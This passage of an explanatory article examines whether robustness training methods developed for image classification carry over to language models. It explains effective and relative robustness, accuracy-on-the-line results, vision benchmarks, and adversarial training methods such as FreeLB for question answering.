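# Do training methods for robustness carry over from vision to language tasks?

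## What does robustness to new data mean, and how is it measured?

In machine learning, a model is robust to distribution shift if it keeps performing well on data that differ from its training data. Developers ordinarily train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This test is a poor measure of robustness because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The resulting score is the model's in-distribution (ID) performance. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score on test data from another source, and it is usually lower, sometimes much lower. For example, a classifier that labels last year's satellite photographs correctly may do worse on next year's, and a question-answering system built on encyclopedia articles may give poor answers about product reviews.

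Researchers have devised many training methods to reduce this loss, called robustness interventions. They developed several of them for image classification, which assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, and later adapted them to text. Testing whether a method carries over requires a measure of robustness that means the same thing in both fields. The large studies of images and of question answering share such a measure, but applying it to text requires some knowledge of how developers train and score a language model.

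### Training and scoring a question-answering model

Developers usually build a language system in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of text without human labels. A typical example is Google's language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its developers took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, masked most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled examples of a single task and may change all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, but fine-tuning takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune a BERT model for question answering in around half an hour on one of Google's machine-learning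 processors.

Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, fine-tunes a model by lowering its average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the right answers. Standard training includes no special steps for robustness, and it is the baseline for every robustness intervention. For a pretrained model, "in-distribution" conventionally refers to the fine-tuning data alone, although the pretraining text may well have included material like the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data.

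Extractive question answering, in which the answer is always a span of words from a given passage, is the task that matters most for the comparison with vision. Its standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers there, which yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. For one passage on the weather, the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity", from the phrase "falls under gravity".

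BERT needs very little modification for this task. The model turns each token of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Fine-tuning adds two more vectors, one for the start of an answer and one for its end. The dot product of the start vector with each token's vector gives that token a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that the answer starts at each token. The end vector scores each token as the possible end of the answer in the same way, and the system returns the span with the highest combined start and end score.

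Scoring the output is less simple, because two people may reasonably highlight slightly different spans. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match, a strict metric, counts such a difference as an error, while the F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the longer phrase is the reference answer and the shorter one is the prediction, the reference has four words once the article is dropped, as it is in the official scoring. Both words of the prediction occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2, and they make up two of the reference's four words, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the model's score is the average over all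 questions.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering existing test examples, such as by adding random noise or simulated fog to photographs. A well-known example for text is AddSent, an attack by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that adds a decoy sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The decoy resembles the correct answer but doesn't contradict it. The attack tries up to five decoys and uses the one that lowers the model's score the most.

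A natural shift involves only unmodified data. In vision, for example, neighbouring frames of a video look alike to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. In text, moving from Wikipedia passages to Reddit posts is a natural shift.

Most of the evidence comparing vision with language concerns dataset shift, a kind of natural shift in which researchers collect two datasets separately for the same task. In vision, a later team built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. For text, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two question-answering test sets, one made from Wikipedia articles and the other from Amazon product reviews.

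Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, can control how much it changed, and seldom needs new labels. But nobody can write a formula for a natural shift like the one from an encyclopedia to kitchenware reviews, and a method that protects against noise may not help with it at all. The new test set in a natural shift may also simply be harder or badly labelled, a concern that does not arise when an experimenter adds light fog to images. The usual check is to have people take both tests. If their scores hold steady while the models' scores fall, difficulty alone cannot explain the fall.

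### Effective and relative robustness

Ranking two models by OOD score is a misleading way to compare their robustness, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) show with a small example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent on the shifted one, while model B scores 90 and 76. B is one point ahead on the shifted set, but it lost 14 points in the move and A lost only 5. If B came from a new training method, someone looking only at OOD scores would credit the method with robustness, when it had only made the model more accurate in general, and by less on the shifted data than on the standard test set.

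What one wants to know is whether a model does better on the shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues therefore define a baseline function β. For any ID accuracy x, β(x) is the OOD accuracy that models without a robustness intervention typically reach. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that baseline:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

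where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. To put numbers on the example, suppose that ordinary models with 80 percent ID accuracy reach 60 percent on the shifted data, and that those with 90 percent reach 76. Then A has an effective robustness of 15 points and B has none.

This quantity alone does not tell anyone whether to use a method. Imagine an intervention that turns model B into a model with A's scores. Effective robustness rises from 0 to 15, and yet the new model gives fewer right answers than the old one on both test sets. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that had the intervention with the same model f without it:

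τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the imagined case, τ is 75 − 76, or −1. An intervention can also make τ positive without making ρ positive. If longer training lifts B to 92 percent ID and 79 percent OOD, τ is +3, but ρ is still zero if ordinary models with 92 percent ID accuracy also reach 79 percent OOD. The gain is worth having, but it comes from higher ID accuracy, so any other way of reaching 92 percent would have produced it too. A useful robustness intervention should make both τ and ρ positive, but few of the image classifiers in the study met this condition.

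### Accuracy on the line

All this assumes that ordinary models follow a common trend. If models with equal ID accuracy had widely scattered OOD accuracies, there would be no baseline to exceed. Older theory gave no reason to expect a trend. It bounded the gap between the two accuracies based on how far apart the two distributions are, but a model's gap could be anywhere within that bound.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, a much closer relationship than the theory required. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. The line was generally below the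 diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a similar pattern for text in more than 100 SQuAD models. The table gives R² values from the two studies, calculated on rescaled axes. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, and 1 means a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small images in ten categories.

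| Source of the training data | Test data | Kind of shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | dataset | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | dataset | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with fog | synthetic | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | natural | 0.984 |
| SQuAD | New York Times articles | dataset | 0.96 |
| SQuAD | Amazon reviews | dataset | 0.94 |
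| SQuAD | AddSent decoys | synthetic | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with Gaussian noise | synthetic | 0.44 |

The axes need rescaling because accuracy and F1 must stay between 0 and 100 percent, while a straight line on ordinary axes eventually leaves that range. Equal gains in points also differ in how much they reduce error. Going from 50 to 55 percent eliminates a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90 to 95 percent eliminates half. The logit function, log(x/(1 − x)), stretches the scale near both ends, so the first gain measures 0.20 and the second 0.75. The probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has nearly the same shape. Researchers use one or the other mostly because the points then lie closer to a line. In the SQuAD study, the R² of the fit for Amazon reviews rose from 0.89 on ordinary axes to 0.94 on probit axes.

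Miller and colleagues also derive the line, and the probit scale with it, from a simple mathematical model. The data fall into two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of spread σ in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has a probit-scaled accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by a and σ by c, then moves μ a distance b in a random direction Δ. The probit-scaled accuracy on the shifted data is a/c times the old value, plus a term proportional to θ·Δ. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so the extra term shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Every linear classifier therefore falls near one line of slope a/c, whatever loss function or regularisation produced it.

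The argument fails if θ and Δ are related. An adversary who knows the model can choose Δ to do the most harm, as in AddSent, or the pretraining data can contain information about Δ, in which case a model may rise above the line. The argument also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found an R² of 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise of the same covariance as the images. The argument rests on a toy model, since real photographs are not Gaussian clouds, but it shows why a new training objective, with no new information about the shift, might only move a model along the line.

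Some natural shifts also lack a usable line, so effective robustness has little meaning on them. Models with 95 percent ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on microscope slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even make the correlation negative, so that models with better ID scores have worse OOD scores.

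### A worked example with F1 scores

The same calculation works with F1 in place of accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' SQuAD study, AllenNLP BiDAF, a comparatively weak model, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on questions about Amazon reviews. BERT-Large scored 92.7 and 80.8. A line through these two points has a slope of (80.8 − 56.2)/(92.7 − 77.2), or about 1.59, so each additional point on SQuAD goes with about 1.6 additional points on Amazon. Both models have an effective robustness of zero measured against this line. Comparing only the drops would make BERT-Large look more robust, because it lost 11.9 points under the shift while BiDAF lost 21.0.

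Two other models, XLNet (a pretrained language model newer than BERT) and a variant called XLNET-123, had almost the same SQuAD score but fell on opposite sides of the line. For XLNET-123's SQuAD score of 94.9, the line predicts an Amazon score of 84.3. The model scored 85.7, about 1.4 points above the line. XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD and 81.7 on Amazon, about 2.9 points below the predicted 84.6. The table adds the human scores from the same study and repeats the calculation with the line drawn on probit axes.

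| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Distance from the line, ordinary axes | Distance from the line, probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 0 | 0 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | −2.9 | −4.1 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | +7.5 | +6.3 |

How robust a model looks depends a good deal on the choice of axes. On ordinary axes, the line would fall to zero F1 on Amazon for a model with 42 F1 on SQuAD and go negative below that, which is impossible. On probit axes, most of XLNET-123's advantage disappears, and the remaining 0.3 points are smaller than the uncertainty in its Amazon score, about 0.6 points either way. The human result holds on both kinds of axes. People lost only 3 points, so the shifted questions were answerable and the models' larger losses were not inevitable.

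A line through two hand-picked models is only an illustration, since a different pair would give a different slope. Studies instead fit the baseline to many models on a rescaled axis. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard ImageNet classifiers and logit axes. Awadalla and colleagues did the same for text with F1 scores, using fully fine-tuned models as the baseline. It is debatable whether ID performance is the right thing to hold fixed, but fitting many models at least shows how much ordinary ones scatter around the line. XLNet and XLNET-123, neither of which is a robustness intervention, have nearly identical SQuAD scores but differ by 4 points on Amazon reviews. A gain of a point or two in a single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that a training method has made it more robust.

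## Did these methods work in vision?

Many of these methods worked on synthetic shifts, but few worked on natural shifts, which matter more for the comparison with language. Most of the evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 pretrained ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. The classifiers included 78 standard models that set the baseline, 86 models with a robustness intervention, and 30 models that other groups had trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

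Some of the interventions used adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered, within a set limit, to raise its loss. Others used data augmentation, which adds blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted copies of the training images. A few changed the network so that shifting an image slightly has less effect on the output. None of the interventions trained on several domains at once, but Taori and colleagues point to a separate study of such methods, DomainBed, in which standard training did as well or better.

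Most of the test conditions were synthetic. They covered 38 types of image corruption (such as blur, snow and JPEG compression), a version of the test set repainted in other styles, and four adversarial attacks. Seven were natural shifts. ImageNetV2 is the repeat collection of ImageNet, and ObjectNet shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. Two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, supplied two tests each. One test scored a single "anchor" frame per clip, and the other counted the worst prediction among up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The last shift, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified.

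### From altered images to unaltered ones

The interventions worked roughly as intended on altered images. One of the best combined two kinds of augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment alters each training image by passing it through a separate image-to-image network and distorting that network's weights and activations. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. A ResNet-50 trained with both had an effective robustness ρ (its distance above the baseline) of 14.2 points on a standard set of corruptions, compared with 13.3 from training directly on four of those corruptions.

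Little of this carried over to ImageNetV2. For example, the collection includes a standard ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 that uses randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the images. Their ID accuracy is nearly equal, at 69.8 and 70.3 percent on ImageNet. Under adversarial attack, the ResNet-18 averaged about 20 percent and the smoothed model about 64. On ImageNetV2, however, the ResNet-18 had a ρ of 0.46 and the smoothed model 0.28, so the smoothed model had no advantage there.

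Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. The first correlation accounts for about 6 percent of the variation, so a model's corruption score is almost useless for predicting how it handles new photographs.

The correlations were higher on the video anchor frames, up to 0.61 with corruptions, but they don't show that training on a corruption produces the robustness. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1 point when the test images had altered saturation, while an ordinary model lost 12. But on neighbouring video frames it lost 18 points, and the ordinary model lost 19. Models trained on one corruption were mostly robust to that corruption alone, so robustness did not carry over reliably even among synthetic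 shifts.

### Where interventions did help

Adversarial training raised ρ on neighbouring video frames, perhaps because the small change between two such frames resembles the change that an attack makes. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But their relative robustness τ was negative on average, which means the training lowered OOD accuracy. For the ResNet-50 models, where a direct comparison is possible, τ averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

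The adversarially trained ResNet-50 models lost accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust despite an average ρ of 4.3. If the unmodified ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, adversarial training must have cut ID accuracy enough to lower the expected OOD accuracy by about 13 points, and the added robustness recovered only about 4 of them. A user who wants correct labels on video would do better with the unmodified model.

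Some simple augmentations passed both tests on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts. The baseline is also less certain for YTBB-Robust, with an R² of 0.83 compared with at least 0.95 for the other three dataset shifts, probably because the video categories don't match ImageNet's well.

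The best results for interventions came from ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced both ImageNet-R and DeepAugment. In its tests, adding AugMix to a model that already used DeepAugment lowered error on ImageNet-R from 57.8 to 53.2 percent, while error on ordinary photographs of the same categories rose from 7.5 to 8.0 percent. Higher ID accuracy therefore cannot explain the improvement on ImageNet-R.

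Taori and colleagues confirmed the effect with their own measure. DeepAugment with AugMix reached a ρ of 11.2 on ImageNet-R for a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 for a ResNet-50. One adversarially trained model that also had layers to remove noise from its internal features reached a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. That result is a clear success on unmodified images by both measures. The success may depend on the type of change, since a painting keeps an object's shape but alters its texture and colour, and distorted training images do something similar.

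The same augmentations gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. They did little on ImageNet-A either, where Hendrycks and colleagues measured 3.9 percent accuracy for a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. A ResNet-50 pretrained on about ten times as much data reached 11.4 percent on ImageNet-A, but its error rate on ImageNet-R was 9.6 points higher than the augmented network's. So even among natural shifts in images, which method did better depended on the test.

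### More data, and what is in it

In Taori and colleagues' study, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1 for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories, 1.5 for several models trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for an EfficientNet trained with 300 million of Google's internal images. The EfficientNet's accuracy fell 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while the baseline predicted a drop of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had a ρ of −0.23.

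Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of shrinking ImageNet. They cut the number of images by factors of up to 32, and in another experiment cut the number of categories to as few as 125. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More images of the same kind therefore do not seem to be enough to improve effective robustness, at least in datasets smaller than ImageNet.

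On ImageNet-R, the models with extra data did far better, with a ρ of up to 29.1. But a billion social media images probably include many paintings and drawings, in which case ImageNet-R is no longer new to the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this by training CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, on different parts of a web dataset, one of natural photographs and another of renditions. On ImageNet-R and a similar test set of sketches, the model trained on natural photographs had an effective robustness much closer to that of a model trained on ImageNet. On shifts between natural photographs, the choice of training data made hardly any difference.

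Much of the apparent robustness to renditions thus came from training on renditions. That can be useful in practice, but it is different from learning a general ability to handle unfamiliar shifts.

### From ImageNet to wildlife cameras

Nearly all these results come from training on ImageNet, so they cannot show whether an intervention would work with other training data. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested newer interventions on three datasets. The first is ImageNet, for which the paper averaged accuracy over five natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The second, iWildCam, contains photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, and its OOD images come from cameras absent from the training data. The third, Camelyon, contains tissue slides from different hospitals.

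The interventions are mostly ways to fine-tune a pretrained model. LP-FT first trains only the final layer, then the whole network. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, and Model Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. RobustViT trains the model to base its decision on the object in the picture. Singh and colleagues applied them to MSN, a model pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and the first three also to a CLIP model trained on some 400 million image-caption pairs.

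With very small training sets, from 1 to about 13 images per category, most interventions on MSN raised both ρ and τ on ImageNet. On small samples of iWildCam, they often raised τ but not ρ. The table shows the results for the full training sets.

| Intervention and pretrained model | ImageNet shifts, ρ | ImageNet shifts, τ | iWildCam, ρ | iWildCam, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT, MSN | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
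| WiSE-FT, MSN | +6.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 | −5.9 |
| Model Soups, MSN | +0.5 | −10.6 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| RobustViT, MSN | +6.7 | +1.1 | – | – |
| LP-FT, CLIP | +19.6 | +13.8 | −3.6 | −6.1 |
| WiSE-FT, CLIP | +22.2 | +16.4 | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| Model Soups, CLIP | +11.0 | +4.3 | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | +30.3 | +10.8 | +8.5 | −23.2 |

All the CLIP rows are positive on ImageNet, but only WiSE-FT remains positive on both measures on iWildCam. LP-FT with CLIP has a τ of +13.8 on the ImageNet shifts but −6.1 on iWildCam. Both tasks are image classification and use nominally the same model and fine-tuning method, so an intervention can fail to transfer even between two vision tasks.

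The τ values for CLIP combine the effect of the intervention with the effect of switching to CLIP, because Singh and colleagues used MSN as the reference model throughout. On ImageNet, LP-FT with CLIP already gains 13.8 points, so most of the 16.4-point gain for WiSE-FT probably comes from CLIP's pretraining. (The ImageNet figures for fine-tuned CLIP are also taken from earlier papers, and the one for Model Soups is for a different version of CLIP.) On iWildCam, switching to CLIP did not help by itself, and WiSE-FT did 10.9 points better than LP-FT with the same pretrained model. The iWildCam result is therefore better evidence for WiSE-FT than the larger numbers on ImageNet.

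On Camelyon, the baseline fitted poorly (R² = 0.50), so τ is the more reliable measure. All the fine-tuning methods improved τ by 7 to 14 points with the full training set, but those applied to MSN did not improve it with about 15,000 images. Whether a method appears to work on a given task can therefore depend on the amount of training data.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports more favourable results for simple methods. In about 100,000 experiments, ordinary augmentations and pretraining improved generalisation, while more complex methods brought limited benefit. The experiments created distribution shifts by using labelled attributes to select the training and test images. This makes the causes of failure easier to isolate, but such controlled shifts differ from the move to a new camera or hospital.

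### Adversarial fine-tuning of newer models

Since CLIP appeared, much of the work on adversarial training in vision has moved from training networks from scratch to fine-tuning CLIP. The basic method, TeCoA, alters ImageNet photographs to raise the model's loss and fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to classify them correctly. FARE, PMG-AFT and LAAT are later variants. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe et al., 2026) compares these methods with standard fine-tuning and with its own method, GRACE. All figures in the table are percent accuracies on unaltered images, except those in the attacks column.

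| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 68.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 74.9 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 43.3 | 60.9 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 24.4 | 41.1 | 25.9 | 44.5 |
| FARE | 47.4 | 13.9 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 47.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 26.8 | 43.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 |
| LAAT | 55.5 | 21.5 | 42.3 | 30.2 | 48.9 |
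| GRACE | 74.2 | 25.4 | 62.6 | 42.1 | 58.5 |

The four existing adversarial methods score 20 to 25 points below standard fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and 11 to 16 points below it on ImageNet-R. Part of this gap comes from their lower ImageNet accuracy, so the raw scores do not show whether ρ is positive. But τ is strongly negative, even on ImageNet-R, where an adversarially trained model had earlier achieved its best result.

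GRACE combines adversarial training with small, restricted weight updates and a penalty that keeps the model's internal features stable. It avoids most of the loss and still withstands about as many attacks as the best existing method. However, it does not beat standard fine-tuning on any of the three natural shifts. GRACE is therefore valuable if one expects attacks, but it gives no extra protection against a new source of images.

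In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the losses. Starting at the input, they replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP model one after another with the matching parts of an adversarially fine-tuned model. On one set of object photographs, replacing just the first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 55.0 percent. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7 percent, and replacing deeper layers added little.

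The early layers seem to filter out noise. The first layer had come to respond more to coarse shapes than to fine detail, where adversarial changes tend to occur. The output of the first attention module barely depended on the image. Its outputs for random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a blank white image, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary model.

The deeper layers behaved differently on familiar and unfamiliar data. Nie and colleagues repeated the replacement on ImageNet, the source of the fine-tuning data, and on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs. On Flowers102, accuracy fell both with and without attacks as they replaced more layers. They attribute this to overfitting to ImageNet in the deeper layers, which combine visual details into meaning. Flowers102 has its own categories, so the experiment tests transfer to a new task as well as to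 new images. Still, it suggests that the useful part of adversarial fine-tuning is only a filter for pixel noise, and that the rest damages what the model learned in pretraining.

Across 16 datasets, ordinary CLIP averaged 69.8 percent accuracy on unaltered images, while three adversarially fine-tuned versions averaged between 49.6 and 56.3 percent. When Nie and colleagues froze all of CLIP's weights and changed only the earliest processing, accuracy on unaltered images was 67.0 percent. Accuracy under attack was 57.2 percent, higher than for any of the three fine-tuned versions. The figures for accuracy under attack are somewhat uncertain, because TeCoA's average falls by only 1.4 points under attack in this study but by 18 in Chopra and colleagues' tests on eight datasets. Both studies found that adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images from other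 datasets.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, blame ImageNet and its category labels. They keep adversarial training but use a million image-caption pairs from the web and train the model to match each altered image with its caption, as in CLIP's pretraining. Their method outperformed earlier adversarial methods on 14 datasets and improved steadily as they added more web data. *AGFT* (2026) reports that one method beat a rival on ImageNet but did worse than it on ImageNet-R and sketches. Both results fit the idea that adversarial fine-tuning can adapt a model too closely to its source data.

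### What counts as a success

Few methods succeeded on natural shifts, if success requires both a positive ρ and a positive τ. The successes include one adversarially trained model on renditions, a few augmentations on single video frames, and WiSE-FT with CLIP on the ImageNet shifts and the wildlife cameras. DeepAugment with AugMix very probably succeeded on renditions too. On plain dataset shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, no intervention limited to ImageNet data improved both measures consistently. The list of successes is much longer for synthetic shifts, where adversarial training earned most of its reputation.

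Moving a question-answering model from Wikipedia to product reviews is also a dataset shift. If adversarial training doesn't help with this shift, that matches its results on ImageNetV2, and we need not assume that adapting the method to text made it less effective.

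## How is adversarial training adapted from images to text?

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. It is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Researchers have either swapped whole words or altered the words' embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent them.

FreeLB and R3F, the two methods in the largest test on question answering, both alter embeddings. FreeLB searches for a harmful change, while R3F adds random noise. R3F's developers designed it for language models, so it isn't really a vision method adapted to text.

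### The image version

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. For an image x with label y, a network with weights θ and a loss L, training aims to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack. It picks the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to standard training.

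Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient ascent. The attack starts from a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step of fixed size in that direction. If the step ends outside the limit, the attack moves back to the nearest permitted point. This move is called projection. After several steps, the network trains on the altered image with its original label.

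On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, the attack took seven steps of size 2 and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is barely visible. To check that this search was good enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so a single run probably does about as well as any other search that follows gradients.

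Adversarial training takes several times longer than standard training because each step of the attack requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2 percent with standard training and 87.3 percent with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network classified 45.8 percent of images correctly under a 20-step attack.

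### Swapping words

A language model receives each word as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two entries. Changing even one word can also change the right answer. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review reverses its sentiment, while changing a pixel's colour value by 8 never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

An attack that swaps words must search through combinations of substitutes. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms per word has about 60 million. According to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), these attacks were so slow that earlier work could train only on a limited number of examples generated in advance.

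Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, sped up the search for adversarial examples with a method called A2T. It computes the gradient of the loss once, ranks the words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings, and replaces them with synonyms in that order. A filter rejects a replacement if it changes the part of speech or if a small language model judges that it changes the meaning of the text too much. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for an earlier attack, TextFooler. Even so, Yoo and Qi generate new examples only once per pass through the training data, and for only a fifth of it.

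Training on these examples cut the attack's success rate by up to 70 percent and gave some protection against a different word-swap attack. Yoo and Qi also report that it sometimes improved accuracy on data from other domains. However, a variant in which BERT proposed the replacement words tended to lower accuracy on both the original data and other domains. BERT's suggestions fit the sentence grammatically but often change its meaning, so this variant may have trained models on wrongly labeled examples.

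### Altering embeddings

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) joined the word embeddings of a text into one long vector and moved it a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. This takes a single step and requires no synonyms or search over words. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise training could have enlarged them until a change of size ε no longer mattered.

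The altered vectors do not correspond to any words, so an attacker who can only type words could never produce them. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from overfitting its training data, and not as a defence.

Adversarial training reduced the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39 to 6.21 percent. It also changed the word embeddings in a sensible way. With ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth-nearest.

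Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy in vision but raised it in language. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) emphasise this contrast and build on it. They aim to improve accuracy on normal text and say they are not trying to produce adversarial examples. Such an improvement is useful, but it is not by itself evidence of effective robustness.

### FreeLB step by step

FreeLB stands for "free large-batch" adversarial training. It applies projected gradient ascent to the embeddings while fine-tuning a pretrained model. Let X be the embeddings of a training text and K the number of steps. FreeLB begins with a small random change δ₀ whose total length is at most ε. It then runs the model on X + δ₀ and computes the loss. One backward pass gives two gradients, one for the weights and one for the embeddings. FreeLB stores the weight gradient and uses the embedding gradient g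 to update the change:

δ ← Π(δ + α g/‖g‖)

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. FreeLB repeats this K times, averages the K stored weight gradients, and updates the weights once.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, the embedding moves by (0.06, 0.08), and the loss rises by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08, or 0.5. Dividing by the length makes every step cover the same distance, however steep the loss is.

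The projection has an effect only if the total change δ is longer than the limit, which is 0.2 in this example. If δ was (0.10, 0.12) before this step, it becomes (0.16, 0.20), which has a length of about 0.256, so FreeLB scales it back to about (0.125, 0.156).

Zhu and colleagues used these values of α and ε for MNLI, a task described below, but they applied the limit to the whole text at once. If a change of length 0.1 were spread evenly over 100 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, each number would change by only about 0.0003.

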